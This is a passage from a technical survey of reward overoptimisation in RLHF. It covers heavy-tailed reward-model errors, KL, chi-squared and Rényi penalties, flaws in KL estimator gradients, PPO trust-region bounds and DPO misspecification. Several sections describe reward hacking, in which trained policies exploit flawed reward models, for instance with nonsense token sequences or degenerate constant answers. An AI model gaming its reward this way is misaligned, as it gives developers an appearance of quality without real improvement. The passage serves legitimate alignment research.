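The tails matter in the same way if a developer discards every response that scores below a threshold. If the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1 and an independent error exceeds x with probability 1/x², keeping only responses with proxy scores above 10 raises the average true reward by about 0.2. Keeping only those above 1,000 raises it by about 0.002, because nearly all such scores come from large errors.

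### Errors that depend on quality

Independence probably fails in practice, because a reward model learns mostly from sensible responses and its scores for poor ones may be more erratic. Suppose the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model matches it exactly except on the 14% of responses whose true reward lies between −2 and −1, where it adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors are unbiased and the model's scores have a correlation of 0.80 with the true reward, so it looks like a good reward model.

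At β = 1, the best policy under the penalty has an average true reward of 0.72, compared with 0 for the reference policy. This average falls to −0.60 at β = 0.5 and approaches −1 as β approaches zero. The errors are light-tailed, but they are larger than the real differences in quality, so nearly all the highest scores go to poor responses.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar example in which errors occur only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. They say the true reward then returns to 0 under strong selection. The correct limit is 1, because better responses need a smaller error to reach a high score, but the true reward still stops growing. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence between error and true reward explains why earlier experiments found that true reward falls under strong optimisation, even though the reward models they measured look light-tailed.

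Different forms of dependence between the true reward and the error have different effects. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyse the case where the two are jointly normal. If the true reward has the larger variance, selecting for ever higher proxy scores raises the true reward without limit, whatever the correlation between it and the error. The examples above show that this doesn't hold for all light-tailed errors, although the paper summarises it as a result about light tails in general.

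Their heavy-tailed example goes beyond the independent case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) had studied in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, because large errors occur mostly on responses with low true reward. In one version, the average true reward is 1 across all responses but about 0.0001 among those with proxy scores above 100.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the small model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama responses matter most, because the theorem concerns text that the reference policy would generate. A light-tailed proxy reward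 suggests that its errors are light-tailed too, but doesn't prove that they are.

A sample of 16,000 would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million responses, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 above Llama's average, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 in average reward. With the same KL, a policy could instead always answer with one of the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses.

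The search seems to have maximised reward regardless of how probable the text was, and it found a string roughly as unlikely as random tokens. A search that balanced reward against probability would test the theorem better.

Strictly speaking, no real reward model can have a heavy tail, because a language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many strings and the reward therefore has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues reply that a tail is heavy for practical purposes if the rewards get large enough and fit a heavy-tailed distribution over the range they cover.

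The rule of thumb from the exact solution implies that, at β = 0.1, the string from the search would need a reward advantage of 134 to dominate the policy. A group of flawed responses with a total probability of one in a million would need only 1.4. Moderately rare responses that the reward model moderately overrates may therefore be a bigger problem than extreme outliers.

Developers can also clip the reward to a fixed range, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But if the true reward is heavy-tailed, clipping adds a new error. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a loss at the lower limit.

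### Would training find the bad policy?

The heavy-tail theorem proves that there is a policy with high proxy reward, low KL and no improvement in true reward, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues note that under an ordinary penalty, such policies are just one of many families that score highly. They think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL, which could still raise the true reward.

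They are more worried about training that holds the KL at a fixed target. Once a policy sometimes exploits an error, finding a more extreme version of the exploit raises the proxy reward without raising the KL much. Improving the other responses also uses up KL but raises the reward much less, so the policy may give up quality in those responses to leave more KL for the exploit. This argument is plausible, but they offer it as a toy model and do not test it.

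Reinforcement learning also trains only on responses that the policy produces. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million, a run that samples 100,000 responses has about a 10% chance of sampling it, unless training makes it more likely. That could happen if milder versions of the exploit also score well, because the policy can then reach the extreme version in small steps. A nonsense string is much harder to find if no similar strings score well.

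### Coverage and stronger penalties

A better penalty would measure how far the reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference policy to the new one. The chi-squared divergence does this, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Define the coverage coefficient C as the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the new policy's own responses. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is C − 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

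average error under π ≤ √C · (root-mean-square error under π_ref).

If C is 4, the new policy's average error is at most twice the error a developer could measure on the reference policy's responses. This holds for any pattern of errors, including errors that depend on a response's quality.

KL gives no such bound because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. A response that becomes 5,000 times more likely contributes 5,000 to the average in χ² but only 8.5 to the average in KL. In the example with errors on poor responses, the best policy at β = 0.5 has a KL of 8 nats but a χ² of about 50 million.

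Rényi divergences put even more weight on large ratios. The Rényi divergence of order α is log(E[(π/π_ref)^α])/(α − 1), where E is the average under the reference policy. It approaches KL as α approaches 1, and at order 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). The table shows how large each divergence is when the policy adds about 10 to the average reward in the 1/t² example.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, before and after | KL | χ² | Rényi, order 3 |
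|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million → 0.5% | 0.038 | 25 | 5.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion → 0.0005% | 0.00007 | 25 | 9.3 |

At the higher threshold, the exploit's KL penalty is almost zero, its χ² penalty is the same, and its order-3 penalty is larger. With a 1/t² tail, the χ² bound is infinite because the root-mean-square reward is infinite, but Hölder's inequality gives a finite bound for orders above 2. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more detailed bound for somewhat thinner heavy tails, which fall like e^(−t^θ) with θ below 1. This bound limits how far the proxy reward can rise at a given Rényi divergence, but it does not guarantee that the true reward improves.

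They also show that best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, resists this failure. It makes any response at most n times as likely, so with n = 64, an exploit that had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing still has less than a 1 in 15,000 chance.

The penalty affects the best policy as well as the bound. Under KL, a response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. Huang and colleagues add a χ² term to the KL penalty, which limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. If R/β is 10, the limit is about 11, compared with about 22,000 under KL alone.

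In an example by Huang and colleagues, the reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. For a training set of 100 comparisons, it gives each of two other responses 0.5% of the time. One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, as is everything else. There is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the reward model may mix them up.

If it does, the best policy under the KL penalty at β = 0.1 gives the worthless rare response 60% of the time, and the true reward falls from the reference policy's 0.26 to 0.20. With the combined penalty at the same β, the policy gives the safe response 93% of the time and the true reward is 0.47. A better choice of β raises the true reward under the KL penalty to 0.42, so much of the difference comes from tuning. Huang and colleagues construct a more complicated example in which no β works well for the KL penalty.

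They prove that their method competes with any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the policy class contains the best policy under the combined penalty. The best β depends on quantities that a developer doesn't know. They also show that no method can have this guarantee when preferences don't follow any single reward.

### Correlated proxies

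Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a weaker assumption, that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 under the reference policy. Their proxy can be wrong by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

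Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case. The true reward consists of r times the proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with the proxy, and nothing is known about the second part. If the proxy gain is g, the change in policy could have reduced the unknown part by up to √(χ² − g²), which gives

gain in true reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

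For a correlation of 0.8, a χ² of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the older bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.38 and the newer one at least 0.46. If the proxy gain is only 0.5, both bounds allow a small loss in true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to measure differences in how often the trained and reference policies reach each combination of situation and action. They did this because the usual KL penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each situation, and small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Higher true reward is better in every row of the table.

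| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
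| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

All the penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, most of the improvement over the usual method came from penalising the situations reached, since KL applied that way scored −48.9. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so the language-model result compares only KL and χ². The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the five KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which a developer could not do.

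The method is also harder to carry out than it appears from the theorem, because a separate network has to estimate the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of reaching a situation. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, so the policy still entered situations that the reference policy never reached. Training the network longer greatly reduced the problem.

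### Tests on language models

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on a language model, using a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. Their method achieved a better worst-case reward than both Laidlaw and colleagues' method and an ensemble of reward models, but this comparison favours it because it optimises worst-case reward. On the true reward, it was only competitive.

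Zhang and colleagues compared KL and Rényi penalties more directly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model, with a stronger reward model standing in for the true reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of the responses. With these rewards, the score from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

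This supports the theory about heavy tails, but it does not show that ordinary reward models have heavy tails. The penalty weight was 1 in every run, and for any given policy the Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties differed in strength as well as shape. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse.

In another experiment, a policy learned to attack a reward model with token sequences that need not make sense as text. The attack produced heavy-tailed rewards without any artificial transformation, and a Rényi penalty again reduced the damage. But unlike in ordinary training, the reward model received the response without the prompt and processed the policy's token IDs as if they came from its own vocabulary.

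Other recent methods don't use a KL penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the reward model's total error on each prompt is at most a fixed amount. Across all the rewards this allows, they minimise the largest gap between the policy's expected reward and that of the best policy for the same reward. On held-out prompts, this reached a peak score of 1.43 from a stronger reward model, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. A method that optimised only for the worst allowed reward peaked at 0.79, apparently because it was too cautious. To get these peak scores, a developer would need to know when to stop training.

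*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the size of the training gradient instead. This steers the policy towards flat regions, where small changes to its parameters have little effect. The paper derives a link between flatness and the reward model's accuracy, and reports that gradient regularization outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments on language models. Periodically resetting the KL penalty's reference policy in those experiments also led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, even though each reset allows the policy to move further from where it started.

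## Is the KL penalty used in training the one in the theorem?

The theorems about the KL penalty assume that training uses its exact value. Nobody can compute that value for a language model, because the KL divergence is an average over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of just 100 tokens. Developers instead estimate the KL from sampled responses, and the training software computes a gradient from the estimate. In several popular programs, that gradient is not the gradient of the KL in the theorems.

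### Three estimators and their gradients

Take a response y that the policy π has just generated, and let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y) be the reference policy's probability for it divided by the policy's own. Three estimators are common:

k1 = −log ρ, k2 = ½(log ρ)², k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

k1 is the log-ratio from the definition of KL, so its average is exactly right, but single values are noisy and can be negative. k3 adds ρ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's responses, so its average is right too. It is never negative and is usually less noisy. The average of k2 is close to the KL only when the two policies are close.

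An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's parameters changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs. If a developer adds the estimate to the loss, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it captures only the change in the estimate. If the developer adds it to the reward instead, training captures only the change in how often each response occurs.

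Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived what each estimator does as a loss on fresh samples:

- **k1** has the gradient ∇log π(y), because the reference policy is fixed. Its average is the sum of π(y) · ∇π(y)/π(y) over all responses, which is the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so the average gradient is zero.
- **k2** has the gradient log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · ∇log π(y). Differentiating the KL itself gives the average of this quantity plus the average of ∇log π(y), which is zero. So k2 has the intended gradient although its value is biased.
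- **k3** has a log term that averages to zero, as k1 does, which leaves −ρ · ∇log π(y). Averaging this over the policy's responses gives minus the sum of π_ref(y) · ∇log π(y), the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). That is the KL in the opposite direction.

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives A 90% of the time, and the policy gives each half the time. The true KL is 0.51. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds of A is −0.55, so minimising the KL raises the probability of A.

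| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.51 | 0 | −0.55 |
| k2 | 0.73 | −0.55 | −0.28 |
| k3 | 0.51 | −0.40 | −0.15 |

Using k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference policy. If the policy gives A only 10% of the time, k3 is 5.8 for A and 1.3 for B. Training then penalises A more heavily and makes it even rarer, although the reference policy prefers it.

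In the loss, k3 pulls the policy towards the reference, but it protects against rare errors in the reward much less than the intended penalty does. KL(π_ref ‖ π) is an average over the reference policy's responses, so it penalises a policy for dropping responses the reference gives, but hardly at all for adding ones the reference almost never gives. Suppose a rare group of flawed responses has a reward Δ higher than all others. By a formula from Tang and Munos, the best policy under this penalty gives the group a share of about 1 − β/Δ, however rare it is. At β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 is enough for the group to make up half of all responses. Under the intended penalty, a one-in-a-million group needs an advantage of 1.4 to reach the same share.

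### Tests of the estimators

Tang and Munos say that two open-source training libraries, TRL and Open Instruct, are probably affected. They also point to the published GRPO pseudocode, which puts k3 in the loss and which many later projects copied.

They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 maths problems, rewarding it for matching the correct answer. With k1 in the loss, the model gained the least reward for a given KL, whatever the penalty weight. k3 and the correct gradient gave similar results, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference, where the two directions of KL nearly agree. In a second experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them. These two models started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but k3 made little progress.

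Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tried k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same kind of maths problems, with penalty weights from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | What the average gradient minimises | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable, with the best scores |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at some weights |
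| k3 in the reward | The intended KL minus a token-level version of the opposite one | Partial or complete collapse at every weight |
| k3 in the loss | A token-level version of the opposite KL | Stable, with lower scores |

With a KL penalty weight of 0.05, Qwen did better with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss, by an average relative gain of 6% on maths tests and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues also tried k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, and this beat k3 in the loss alone. That suggests the gradient matters more than the choice of estimator.

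Another possible explanation is that, at the same weight, k3 in the loss held the policy back more than the other method did. Scores fell as the weight rose in both set-ups. Tang and Munos compared the two methods at equal KL and saw little difference. All these maths experiments used a reward that checks whether the answer is correct, so they do not test whether either version protects against a faulty reward.

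### Tokens, whole responses and clipping

The KL between two policies equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token, so many programs add up a loss computed at each token. The sum has the right value, but its gradient is incomplete because it omits each token's effect on which contexts come later. Suppose both policies begin half of their responses with "However". After "However" they differ by 10 nats over the rest of the response, and after any other opening they are identical. Using "However" less often would reduce the KL, but the token-level loss has no gradient in that direction, because both policies give the first token the same probabilities.

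In the imitation experiment, the gradient for whole responses reduced the KL faster than the best token-level gradient. The whole-response gradient is noisier, but developers can remove some of the noise by leaving out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which a later token cannot affect.

k3 is a poor choice for whole responses because it contains ρ itself. If a long response is e⁵⁰ times more likely under the reference policy, ρ is about 5 × 10²¹. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, had to work with whole responses because diffusion language models do not generate text one token at a time. On Sudoku puzzles, training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward, k1 collapsed, and k3 stagnated.

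Even an exact KL penalty limits only the total change, regardless of where in the response the change occurs. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that learn from a majority vote among their own answers. Such a model can earn full reward by always giving the same answer, and changing the few answer tokens increases the KL far less than changing the reasoning before them. The paper makes this argument about a token-level k3 penalty, but it also applies to the exact KL.

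Many developers also clip the log-ratio to between −τ and τ so that a few extreme responses don't dominate the estimate. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that clipping reduces sampling error but leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more data can't remove. The mismatch is at most β times the average amount clipped off.

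Their theory recommends a threshold that clips fewer responses as the sample grows. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95% confidence, it would clip about the most extreme 14%. This rule minimises a bound on the error in measuring the objective. A developer worried about reward errors might want a different rule, because the responses with the largest log-ratios are often those whose probability has risen most, which the penalty is meant to restrain. With τ = 5 and β = 0.1, the penalty on any response is at most 0.5. If the reference policy gives a flawed response with probability one in a million, a policy that always gives it scores higher than the reference policy once the response's reward advantage exceeds 0.5. Without clipping, the advantage would have to exceed 1.4.

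### PPO's clipped objective

PPO, the algorithm GRPO is based on, uses a second surrogate. After each batch of responses, it estimates how much a changed policy would improve the average reward. The responses come from the old policy, so PPO reweights them by the ratio of new to old probability at each token. This estimate is accurate only for small policy changes, because a changed policy also reaches different contexts.

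The theorem behind this approach bounds the prediction error. Its original form gives less weight to later rewards, which language-model training does not do. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that without this discounting the theorem permits no update at all. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version for responses of at most T tokens:

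true improvement ≥ predicted improvement − 2ξT(T − 1)D².

Here ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and D is the largest distance between the old and new next-token distributions in any context. (The distance is the total variation, the most that the probability of any event changes.)

The bound is valid but almost useless for responses of realistic length. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers responses of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL of at most 0.0001 at any token. The classical bound then allows an error of 1,677, although no improvement can exceed 1. The paper's own bounds are much tighter, but the best ones still allow an error of 8.2 in the same example, or 4.1 with more information about the policies. One of its formulas implies that certifying a predicted gain of 0.01 would require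 a KL below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ in every context.

Qi and colleagues also give a bound that sums the average distance over the tokens of a response and subtracts 4ξ times that sum from the predicted improvement. Because the predicted improvement is at most 2ξ times the same sum, this bound can limit how much damage an update does but can never guarantee an improvement.

PPO does not enforce the theorem's condition. It removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability further once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues point out that the total variation is half the average of |ratio − 1| over all tokens, while PPO checks only the sampled token. PPO clips a rare token that rises from 0.01% to 1%, because the ratio is 100, even though only about one percentage point of probability has moved. It does not clip a common token that falls from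 99% to 80%, because the ratio is 0.81, even though 19 points have moved.

Doubts about whether the KL penalty used in training is the one in the theorem predate its use in reasoning models. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites earlier work which found that PPO cannot strictly limit how far the policy moves. That work attributed PPO's success to informative gradients, other stabilising techniques and the general robustness of gradient methods.

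More recently, Li and colleagues prove that a small average KL does not limit how large the KL can be in a single context, because the policies may differ greatly only in very rare contexts. They also note that the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can compute different probabilities from the same model, so the two policies may differ before any update.

Their remedy discards every response in which any token exceeds a KL limit, though it can check only the contexts that appear in sampled responses. Qi and colleagues instead clip according to an estimate of the distance between the distributions. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, training was more stable than with GRPO and results on competition maths were better.

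A simpler explanation for PPO's success than the theorem is that the predicted improvement has the same gradient as the true improvement at the old policy, so a small enough step in that direction helps. The theorem is meant to establish how small the step must be, but the resulting step is too small to use. The theorem also applies only to the reward used in training, so it wouldn't protect against a wrong reward.

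### Measured overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem by using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained policies against a weaker proxy reward model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

Wang and colleagues, whose regret-based method appeared in the previous section, repeated the comparison in 2026 with a small Qwen model and no KL penalty. The gold reward peaked at a KL of 27 nats under PPO and 39 under GRPO. By then the proxy had risen about twice as much as the gold reward, though the size of this gap means little because the two reward models need not share a scale. Training without a penalty improved the policy until the KL was quite large, after which further training made it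 worse, and PPO's clipping did not prevent the decline.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) test the penalty more directly in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared its summaries with human-written ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 25.6% of these comparisons.

They used two reward models, an ordinary one and an adjusted version of it. To make the second, they repeatedly used the model to pick the best of 64 responses, then adjusted it to lower the scores of those picks relative to the reference policy's responses. The adjusted model still had to predict the human comparisons well. This makes it pessimistic about responses that score highly without support in the data.

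| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL with penalty | KL without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy improved greatly with the penalty and became much worse than the starting model without it. With the pessimistic reward model, the penalty made the results worse. The experiment shows that a policy can be good at a very large KL if the reward is reliable there. It doesn't show that pessimism beats a KL penalty, because the best results in the two rows are nearly equal. The training and evaluation relied on fairly small models and a single kind of task, and the theorem Xu and colleagues prove for their method covers choosing the best of several responses, not PPO.

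### Training with checkable rewards

Many developers who train models on maths or code have dropped the KL penalty. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a typical case, omits it from both the reward and the loss. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match, −1 for a wrong answer and −2 for a missing one. When the reward is nearly always right, the penalty has little error to guard against and mainly limits what the model can learn by keeping it close to the reference policy.

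Shah and colleagues found support for this in a task where Qwen3-4B predicts the inputs or outputs of code. Training without a penalty gave the best results. But the penalty mattered when training was asynchronous, meaning the model learned from responses generated by versions of itself several updates old. On an arithmetic puzzle with delays of 5 to 20 updates, training without a penalty became unstable, while k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept it stable. They note that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one can close this gap.

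There are other reasons to keep some penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty, the objective makes no reference to the original model, so training may destroy abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In *GuirlVG* (2025), where a model learns to locate items on a screen, tuning the penalty's weight clearly improved the results. The right weight seems to depend on the task even when a program can check the answers.

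### Which successes the theorem can explain

The formula for the best penalised policy applies most directly to k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss, when both use fresh samples and whole responses, because these methods at least follow the gradient of the theorem's objective. The same explanation can apply to k3 in the loss while the policy stays near the reference. Farther away, its stability must come from something else, perhaps a pull towards the reference that is still strong enough. Runs with k1 in the loss have no penalty on average, so the theorem cannot explain any success they have.

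A correct gradient cannot explain the asynchronous results either, because none of the four set-ups that Shah and colleagues tested has one when the samples come from an older policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that k2 also loses its correct gradient in this case. A plausible explanation is that the penalty slows changes to the policy, so the old responses stay relevant for longer.

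The case where the penalty helped most is the hardest to explain. Xu and colleagues' policy with the ordinary reward model had a KL of 9.2 nats. At that distance, the bound Pinsker's inequality puts on the change in an event's probability is greater than 1, so it rules nothing out. The formula for the best policy could still account for the result if the reward model's errors were thin-tailed and unrelated to quality, but the experiment did not test that. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest an explanation that needs weaker assumptions. Optimising against a flawed reward tends to help before it harms, and the penalty may have worked mainly by stopping the policy before further optimisation did harm.

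## Does training directly on preferences give the policy the theory promises?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons in one stage, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It needs no fresh samples and no KL estimator, so it avoids the gradient errors described in the previous section. Its derivation uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and this step is exact only if the policy can be any distribution over responses.

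### From the best policy to the DPO loss

DPO uses this formula in reverse. Any policy π that gives every response some probability is the best policy for the reward

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where β is again the weight of the KL penalty. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If y⁺ is the response that the annotator preferred and y⁻ the other one, the logistic loss on the comparison becomes

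−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

Training minimises the sum of this loss over all comparisons. Researchers call β log(π/π_ref) the implicit reward because it replaces a reward model's score.

Suppose annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1, and β is 0.1. The loss is lowest when the policy's odds of A over B are e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000, times the reference policy's. The KL-optimal policy has the same odds.

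The critical step is replacing π with a network's policy. If the network can produce every distribution over responses, every reward has a matching policy, so searching over policies is equivalent to searching over all rewards. With Bradley-Terry preferences and enough comparisons, DPO then has the same optimum as two-stage training, which fits a reward model and then optimises the policy. A network that can produce only some distributions may have no policy that matches the true reward.

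Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) state in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that the policy class must contain the KL-optimal policy for every reward within a fixed range, and that even the derivation of DPO needs this condition. A model with 8 billion weights cannot fully meet it, because the model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses.

### A policy class that is too small

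Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds when no policy in the class matches the true reward. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and an optimiser that always reaches the minimum. DPO then finds the expressible reward whose win rates are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward to cyclic preferences minimises the same divergence, but here the mismatch comes from the policy class instead of the annotators.

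In their example, responses 1, 2 and 3 have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is best. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Apart from a constant, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, so the policy can't raise the probabilities of responses 1 and 2 together.

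Each pair on its own would give a different θ. Response 1 leads response 3 by 1, which fits βθ = 1. Response 2 leads response 1 by 1, which fits βθ = −1/2, and it leads response 3 by 2, which fits βθ = −2. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO ends near θ = 1/β. The table shows the results for β = 1.

| Training | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
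|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 1 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Two-stage, with the true reward | −1.0 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With the lopsided data, DPO makes response 1 seven times as likely as the better response 2, and the policy ends up worse than the one it started from. Two-stage training can't do worse than the reference policy if it uses the true reward and reaches its optimum, because it can always stay at θ = 0, where the KL penalty is zero. In practice, though, the reward model is also a network of limited size and may get the reward wrong.

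A short calculation shows that, for any β, θ becomes positive once comparisons of 1 with 3 are about 3.6 times as common as comparisons of any other pair. The paper's general set-up would avoid the failure in this example, because it draws both responses from the reference policy, which makes all pairs equally common. But many preference datasets contain responses from other sources, so uneven counts are realistic.

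A second parameter would remove the problem. The policy could then be any distribution over the three responses, and DPO would recover the true rewards from any mix of comparisons that connects the responses.

### Adding freedom to the reward

Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training. These numbers may vary only in ways that would leave the best policy in two-stage training unchanged, at least when β is large. In the example, responses 1 and 2 must therefore get the same number. If that number is 1.5, response 3 gets 0 and βθ = −1/2, the totals are 1, 2 and 0. The differences between these totals match the true reward differences for every pair, so the result no longer depends on the comparison counts. At β = 1 the expected reward is 2.20, which is below 2.42 because the method relies on an approximation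 that is accurate only for large β.

AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of three language models, two benchmarks and two kinds of training data, measured by how often the model gave the better response a higher probability. The researchers also checked the answers that Llama-3.1-8B wrote on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. Training on general preference data raised accuracy from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO, though DPO lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects they list. After training on other questions from the same exam, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

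These gains do not establish that the policy class was the problem. Gopalan and colleagues note that the weights usually far outnumber the comparisons. The gradients of the different responses are then probably linearly independent. If so, the added numbers satisfy the constraint exactly only when they are all zero, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. AuxDPO's practical loss only penalises violations of the constraint, so the numbers can still differ from zero, and some of the benefit may come from a regularising effect.

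They also varied the share of weights that training could change. Accuracy generally rose with that share, with diminishing returns above 75%. AuxDPO's advantage was clear when training could change only the last layer or a small low-rank adapter, which fits the theory. But DPO also trailed AuxDPO when every weight could change. A larger network can fit any finite set of comparisons, but how it ranks other responses depends on generalisation, which the projection theorem doesn't describe.

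### Pairs that a network can barely separate

Real training rarely reaches the exact minimum. A useful guarantee would therefore ensure that when the loss is close to the lowest the network can reach, the ranking error is also close to its lowest achievable value for that network. Classical consistency theory provides such a guarantee only for the class of all functions. Mohri and Zhong apply the newer theory for restricted classes to preference losses, and prove that under certain conditions no such guarantee exists.

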